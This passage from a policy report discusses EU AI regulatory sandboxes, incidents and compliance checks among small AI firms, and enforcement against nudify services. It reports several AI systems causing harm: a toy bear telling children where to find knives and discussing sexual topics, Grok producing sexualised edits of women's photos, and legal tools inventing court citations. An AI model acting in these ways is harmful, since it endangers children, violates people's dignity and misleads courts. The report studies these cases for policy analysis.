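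The start-up would have to do much of this work even without a sandbox, since it must document and test its product. The sandbox adds the application, the meetings and the reports to the authority. In a December 2026 recommendation, EU governments asked countries to keep the administrative burden low for both authorities and innovators, according to The Brussels Times.

Ahern worries instead that too few firms will want to join. Participants have to show a regulator their trade secrets and perhaps their mistakes, but they get no relaxation of the rules and no presumption that their product complies. Firms that follow official technical standards get that presumption once the standards exist. Advisers have told her that large, well-resourced companies may therefore skip the sandbox and rely on lawyers and their own testing.

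That would not be a bad outcome for small firms, because it would leave more places for companies that can't afford lawyers. Spain's 44 applications for 12 places also suggest that demand is not the main constraint, at least while there is only one sandbox. *The Evolution of the FCA Sandbox* (McKee and Troullinou, 2022) reports that the UK's FCA had received more than 500 applications by 2022, though firms there have a stronger reason to apply because they need authorisation.

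### Uneven capacity and the softest regulator

A sandbox authority needs people who understand machine learning, product safety, data protection and fundamental rights. Rich or large countries can hire them more easily. Marcelin (2026) warns in *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a briefing for the European Parliament, that some national authorities may get more resources than others. A start-up in a country with a poorly resourced sandbox could then wait longer for worse advice than a competitor in a neighbouring country.

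Sharing a sandbox is the obvious remedy for small countries, but Ahern saw no sign in 2025 that any planned to do so. Experience with cross-border financial sandboxes is not encouraging. The common rules the Commission adopted in November 2026 should make procedures more similar, but can't provide staff.

Differences between countries also let a provider pick the authority with a reputation for asking the easiest questions, which Ahern calls "sandbox arbitrage". Governments have a motive to allow this because they hope a popular sandbox will attract AI companies.

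The danger that firms will shop for a lenient authority is smaller in the EU than with waiver sandboxes, because an EU authority can offer at most generous advice and protection from fines. Inspectors in other countries could still find that the product breaks the law. Only one sandbox is working, so firms cannot yet choose between them and the concern is untested. If each authority published its answers to common questions, unusually soft advice would be easy to spot.

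### A seal of approval that outlasts the test

Critics quoted by The Regulatory Review say that sandboxes create a façade of legitimacy. The funding research gives this objection some support. Investors started to respond in the first quarter after firms entered the UK sandbox, before a six-month test could have finished. They seem to have responded to admission itself, which shows only that the regulator found the idea promising.

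An employer choosing hiring software could make the same mistake. A start-up might advertise its part in an official sandbox, then update its model several times. Three years later the claim would still be true, but the employer would be buying a different version from the one tested.

Defenders can reply that a participant has at least faced questions that most of its competitors have not. Some scrutiny is better than none, if customers know what it covered. Authorities could put the version number and test dates on every exit document and forbid participants from advertising their admission before the test ends. These measures would cost very little, but they might reduce the funding benefit if it depends on investors reading too much into the label.

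### Places available and firms affected

The objection about numbers is the hardest to answer. The Commission's rough estimate of 7,000 SMEs with high-risk systems excludes micro-enterprises, such as the eight-person start-up. The table compares the estimate with several possible levels of capacity.

| Capacity | Places a year | Share of 7,000 firms | Years to serve them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain's first round only | 12 | 0.2% | 583 |
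| A sandbox of that size in all 27 countries | 324 | 4.6% | 22 |
| Two groups of 25 a year in all 27 countries, as at the FCA | 1,350 | 19% | 5 |

Even the last row is optimistic, because it assumes that Malta can run a sandbox as large as the UK financial regulator's, that every place goes to an SME, and that no firm needs a second place for another product. At full capacity, the EUSAiR pilots would have reached about 1% of the 7,000.

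Money is another limit. At Spain's planned cost of €358,000 per project, serving all 7,000 firms would cost about €2.5 billion. Later rounds should be cheaper because the authority has already set up the scheme. But the planned cost per project is more than the €226,000 that a 20-person firm would spend on its first year of compliance in the high-cost example above. For some firms, a grant to hire a consultant might be better value.

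Ahern, drawing on World Bank work, writes that sandboxes help "the chosen few, not the many", while innovation hubs answer questions from far more small firms, and sooner. Europe already has more than 150 publicly supported digital innovation hubs, but the Commission now wants them to focus on helping firms adopt AI. The Act's help desks and guidance channels may be better placed to answer legal questions.

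The comparison looks different if firms outside the sandbox can use lessons from it. As an invented example, suppose that taking part saves each of 12 firms 1,000 hours of work, and that guidance based on their cases saves each of 7,000 other firms 20 hours. The participants save 12,000 hours in total and the other firms save 140,000. The guidance would still save more time overall if it saved each firm only two hours. An authority that is short of staff might therefore help more small firms by writing up its 12 cases properly than by admitting a thirteenth firm.

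## Incidents and compliance checks among small AI firms

Sandboxes have so few places that most small firms will sell their AI products before any regulator has looked at them. If many of those products are unsafe, records of harm and compliance checks should show it. They clearly do in one market, websites that make fake nude images of real people. In most other markets, the records leave out the size of the firm or the number of similar systems that caused no harm.

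### Websites that make fake nudes

"Nudify" sites use AI to turn an ordinary photograph of someone, usually a woman, into a fake nude. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) counted 181 of them in March 2026. Together the sites had more than 40 million visitors a month, though this total probably counts people who used several sites more than once. The largest site had about 9 million, and the others averaged roughly 170,000 each.

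Since July 2025, sites that show pornography in the UK have had to verify that visitors are adults. Of the 163 nudify sites that seemed to be accessible from the UK on 1 April 2026, only two did so. Another 61 asked visitors to click "yes" to confirm they were 18, and 100 didn't ask.

This is the best direct evidence of an unsafe long tail in AI, but it is unclear how small the businesses are because their headcounts are unknown. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue also found that linked groups of operators often run several sites with shared hosting and branding, so there are fewer businesses than sites, perhaps far fewer.

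The UK's age-check rule applies to small sites too, and most of these sites seem to have ignored it, so the problem didn't come from a size exemption either. The sites show what happens when enforcement fails to reach small sellers, which is only half of the long-tail claim. They are little help in predicting what an honest start-up would do if lawmakers exempted it.

### AI toys and companion apps

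In November 2025 the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published tests of several AI toys. The worst was Kumma, a talking teddy bear from FoloToy, a Singapore-based company. It told testers where to find knives and matches, and in longer conversations it discussed sexual topics in detail. FoloToy withdrew the bear for a safety review and resumed sales before the end of the month.

The bear ran on a model from OpenAI, which cut off FoloToy's access after the report. Both companies had some control over the risk, since OpenAI built the model for general use and FoloToy put it in a child's toy without adequate safeguards. Other toys in the test did better, so FoloToy's own choices probably mattered a good deal. But the group tested only a handful of toys, none from a large toymaker, so the results can't show whether small toymakers do worse than large ones.

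The best-known companion app case also involves a fairly small company, Character.AI. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued the company after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to one of its chatbots. Character.AI later barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations. The two sides agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot had caused the death.

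We may learn little about smaller companion apps from official investigations. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission demanded information on companion chatbots from Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Starting with the companies that have the most users is sensible, but the resulting records will contain hardly anything about the many smaller apps.

### Invented citations in court filings

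Court records are more useful because they name the lawyers, so researchers can look up the size of their firms. AI tools sometimes invent court cases, and lawyers have cited these in filings without checking. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examines 114 US cases in which this happened between June 2023 and October 2025, involving 129 law firms and government offices.

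| Size of firm | Number involved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One lawyer | 65 | 50.4% |
| 2–25 lawyers | 51 | 39.5% |
| 26–100 lawyers | 4 | 3.1% |
| More than 100 lawyers | 7 | 5.4% |
| Government | 2 | 1.6% |

Firms with up to 25 lawyers account for 90% of the total. All five lawyers who appeared in more than one case were from small firms or worked alone, and courts called out one of them four times in 30 days. Pfefferkorn suggests overworked lawyers with little support may find these tools especially tempting.

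But small firms also dominate the American legal profession. About half of lawyers in private practice worked alone in 2005, according to a detailed but old count by the American Bar Foundation. That is close to their share of the cases, so working alone may not make a lawyer more likely to file an invented citation. Firms with more than 100 lawyers employed about one in six private-practice lawyers and do seem under-represented in the cases, perhaps because they have more people to check a filing or because they appear in court less often for their size.

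Large firms make the same mistake. Two firms in the sample, K&L Gates and Morgan & Morgan, each have more than 1,000 lawyers. AEI's *A Ceaseless Struggle* recounts that the elite firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a federal judge in April 2026 for a filing full of AI errors, including made-up citations.

Invented citations are unusually easy to detect because the other side has a reason to look up every case its opponent cites. This check still fails sometimes. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Court* describes a Mississippi lawsuit in which both sides filed invented citations and local lawyers signed off on them. The judge found the errors and removed every lawyer from the case.

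Courts have also begun to make offenders pay. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, an Illinois firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that discovered their fake citations. Such a payment gives opponents a reason to check citations, and it would hurt a solo lawyer far more than a large firm. Similar errors in hiring software would be much harder to count, because a rejected applicant has no opposing lawyer checking the ranking.

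### What incident counts leave out

To tell whether small firms are more dangerous, researchers need to know how many systems those firms have in use and how many people the systems affect. The answer can change depending on whether researchers divide the number of incidents by systems or by people affected, as in this invented example.

| | Small firms | Large firms |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 90 | 10 |
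| Systems in use | 9,000 | 100 |
| People affected by the systems | 10 million | 100 million |
| Incidents per 100 systems | 1 | 10 |
| Incidents per million people | 9 | 0.1 |

Small firms cause 90% of the incidents in the example. Their systems are one-tenth as likely to have an incident as large firms' systems, but people who use or encounter them are 90 times as likely to experience one. The rate per system is more useful to a regulator deciding which systems to inspect, while the rate per person and the severity of the incidents matter more in deciding whether an exemption puts the public at risk.

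No public register gives these numbers for AI. Incident databases depend heavily on press reports, and journalists are more likely to write about a famous company's chatbot than about a ranking tool used by forty employers. This makes small firms look safer than they are. A database that counted every nudify site as a separate small firm would make them look more dangerous than they are.

### Few employees, many users

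Sorting incidents by headcount can also mislead, because some firms with very few employees reach millions of people. The figures in the table come from the companies themselves or from press reports from the time.

| Company | Date | Employees | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, messaging | February 2014 | 55 | 450 million a month |
| Midjourney, AI images | 2023 | about 40 | more than 15 million sign-ups |
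| Telegram, messaging | March 2024 | about 50 | 900 million a month |
| Character.AI, AI companions | August 2024 | about 130 | about 20 million a month |

All four firms had fewer than 250 employees, the EU's staff limit for a medium-sized firm, although some would have exceeded the EU's financial limits. WhatsApp had about 8 million users per employee. Two of the firms don't primarily sell AI, but they show how widely a small team can distribute any software. Telegram also hosts many of the bots that make fake nudes.

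Character.AI had a small staff, but its chatbots reached more people than most large companies' AI products. In a database that sorted incidents only by firms' number of employees, a serious failure at Character.AI would count as evidence that small firms are dangerous.

### Harm from the largest companies

The largest public misuse of AI to undress people in photographs in early 2026 involved Grok, a chatbot from a major laboratory, xAI. Users of the social network X asked it to make changes, often sexual and humiliating ones, to photographs that women had posted. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found more than 428,000 posts from between November 2025 and 1 April 2026 that asked for changes to women's clothes or appearance, though Grok may not have carried out every request.

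xAI limited image editing to paying users on 9 January and added further safeguards on 14 January. Grok then appears to have stopped producing the images, although people still made more than 15,000 requests in March. Some sexualised images from December remained on the platform in late March.

Grok's case counts against the idea that harm comes mainly from obscure firms. It also shows that harm can stop faster when it comes from one product than when it is spread across many sites. After the public and governments put pressure on xAI, a few changes to one product blocked most of the requests, whereas pressure on one nudify site does not affect the other 180.

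Large suppliers also play a part in many incidents at small firms. Only 34 of the 114 court cases Pfefferkorn studied identify the AI tool, and 18 of those involve ChatGPT. Others involve tools from Westlaw, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and LexisNexis. The lawyers should have checked the citations, but the false cases came from products that much larger companies built and sold.

Recording only a small law firm as responsible would hide that one supplier's error can recur at many customers. If a thousand dental practices bought the same biased hiring tool, a register might list a thousand small offenders when it would be most useful to fix the problem at the supplier. Suppliers can fairly reply that most of their customers use the same tools without incident.

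### Checks on New York City's hiring law

New York City has the longest record of checks on whether businesses obey an AI law. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers there that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The law applies to employers of any size, and the penalty for a violation can reach $1,500 a day.

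The audit compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If the tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the selection rate is 0.5 for men and 0.4 for women. Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives an impact ratio of 0.8. American regulators often treat a lower ratio as a sign of possible discrimination, though the city's law doesn't set a minimum.

A dental practice with thirty applicants a year has too little data for a meaningful ratio. The city lets employers that use the same product pool their data, which makes the law more workable for small businesses, but the published ratio may be a poor guide to how the tool performs at any one employer.

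For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students looked for audits and notices from 391 employers as a keen job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audits and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not use automated tools, and others may have sent the notice by email. Employers can also decide for themselves whether a tool influences hiring enough for the law to apply. Of the 26 that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

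It is unknown how many of the 391 had a duty to publish. With 18 audits published, the compliance rate would be 90% if 20 had that duty and 9% if 200 did.

Employers may also have chosen to publish their more favorable audits. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. They also said that some clients had paid for an audit and then kept it private.

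Large employers also seem to publish few bias audits. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 audits they could find up to early November 2024, which covered only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, the largest in the United States by revenue. According to an industry report they cite, more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, which often includes automated screening. Some may have no job openings in New York or use no covered tool, but the low figure suggests that non-disclosure isn't limited to small employers.

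The city itself checked very little. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller. The responsible city department had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. The department relied on complaints, but 75% of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the department. It has since agreed to most of the recommended changes.

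Broader sweeps suggest that poor compliance is common among businesses in general. In early 2024, privacy regulators from around the world checked more than 1,000 websites and apps and found at least one manipulative design feature in 97% of them. Company size can't explain much of a failure rate that high.

No audit from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare small AI firms' compliance with that of large ones. To make the comparison, a regulator would have to randomly sample employers in each size class and inspect the tools they use. Searching for published documents isn't enough, because it can't distinguish an employer that ignores the law from one that doesn't use AI.

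### The EU ban on nude-image systems

EU lawmakers responded to fake nudes by banning the AI systems that generate them, regardless of the firm's size. The ban, which applies from 2 December 2026, wasn't in the European Commission's original proposal for the 2026 amendment to the AI Act. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the Council introduced it in March 2026 and that Parliament proposed a similar one.

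The ban covers AI systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. It also covers systems that make child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks it by selling a system in either of two situations:

- The system is meant to make such material.
- Users can predictably and repeatedly make such material without major technical changes, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it.

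The second situation could affect an eight-person company that sells an ordinary photo editor. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found people discussing how to misuse general editing, face-swap and clothes-changing apps, so a developer can't assume that an innocent purpose is enough. The European Parliament and Council say the safeguards must be reasonable for the particular system and in line with the state of the art, but don't list the provider's size among the factors to consider.

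This will cost honest small developers money, and part of the cost is fixed. A company that builds on a large supplier's model may be able to use the supplier's filters, while one that builds on an open model may have to add its own. A uniform rule seems easy to defend in this case, because a person in a fake nude suffers the same harm whether eight people or 8,000 made the software, and some image tools exist only to cause that harm.

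A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system in order to make the prohibited material. Since the AI Act doesn't treat people who use AI for private purposes as deployers, a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate falls under criminal law instead.

ComplexDiscovery's *EU Rewrites the AI Act’s Clock and Bans Nudification Tools* notes that the ban on these tools carries the Act's highest penalties. But the maximum fine is lower for SMEs, so a nudify business with €1 million in turnover could be fined at most €70,000, less than a month's sales. Authorities can also order it to stop selling the system, which would be a much greater threat if they could enforce the order.

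### Reaching small and foreign sellers

The ban divides enforcement in a way that may work better against large companies than small ones. Grok would come under the AI Office, because xAI builds it on its own model. The Office is a single authority that can demand information, inspect premises in the EU and impose daily penalties. A nudify site built on someone else's model would usually fall to national authorities, which may have trouble finding out who owns the site.

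A single country also has limited power to pressure a site by cutting off its customers. The ten most popular nudify sites received 161 million visits from December 2025 to February 2026, of which about 3.1 million came from the UK. A British block would have cut their visits by roughly 2%. The EU has more leverage because 27 countries can act under the same rule.

The record of action against individual sellers is mixed:

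- In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudify sites. By June 2025 ten had gone offline or become unavailable in California, and one company had agreed to pay $100,000.
- In November 2025 the UK's online safety regulator, Ofcom, fined the company behind one nudify site £50,000 for failing to check visitors' ages.
- Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the American maker of the companion app Replika, €5 million in 2025, two years after it had first ordered the company to stop using Italians' data.
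- The Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, €30.5 million in 2024. It said that earlier fines from other European authorities hadn't changed the company's behaviour.

These cases show that authorities can identify some small or foreign companies and sometimes push them out of a market. Collecting a fine from a company with no staff or property in Europe is harder. Raising the penalty may add very little deterrence, as with other firms that can't pay for the harm they cause.

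Patane (2026), in *(Don’t) Look at This Photograph*, reports that nudify services continue to multiply and adapt. So acting against the sellers one at a time is unlikely to be enough. Enforcers may do better by going to the large companies that small sellers depend on. Lakatos reviewed 85 nudify sites in *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* and found signs that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and that 53 let users sign in with a Google account.

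App stores show how quickly such companies can act. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could digitally undress women. Together, the apps had 705 million downloads. The stores removed most of them, but the Institute for Strategic Dialogue still found nudify apps in March. By June, the same searches returned none, although general editing apps that people can misuse are harder to find by keyword.

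Losing a single supplier can close even a very large site. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) gives the example of Mr.DeepFakes, a site for fake pornography with more than 650,000 users. It shut down in May 2025 after an unnamed service provider cut it off permanently and the site lost data. Suppliers can also cut off a lawful business by mistake, and a small one that lost its hosting could fail before anyone reviewed the decision. A right to a quick appeal would reduce that risk.

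The UK's Crime and Policing Act, which became law in April 2026, goes further than fines by making it a crime to supply nudification tools. It also gives platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images reported as non-consensual. But when people make fake nudes with free software on their own computers, there is no seller to prosecute or host to cut them off. For those cases, the UK has relied since February 2026 on a separate offence of creating such images of adults, or asking someone else to, without consent.
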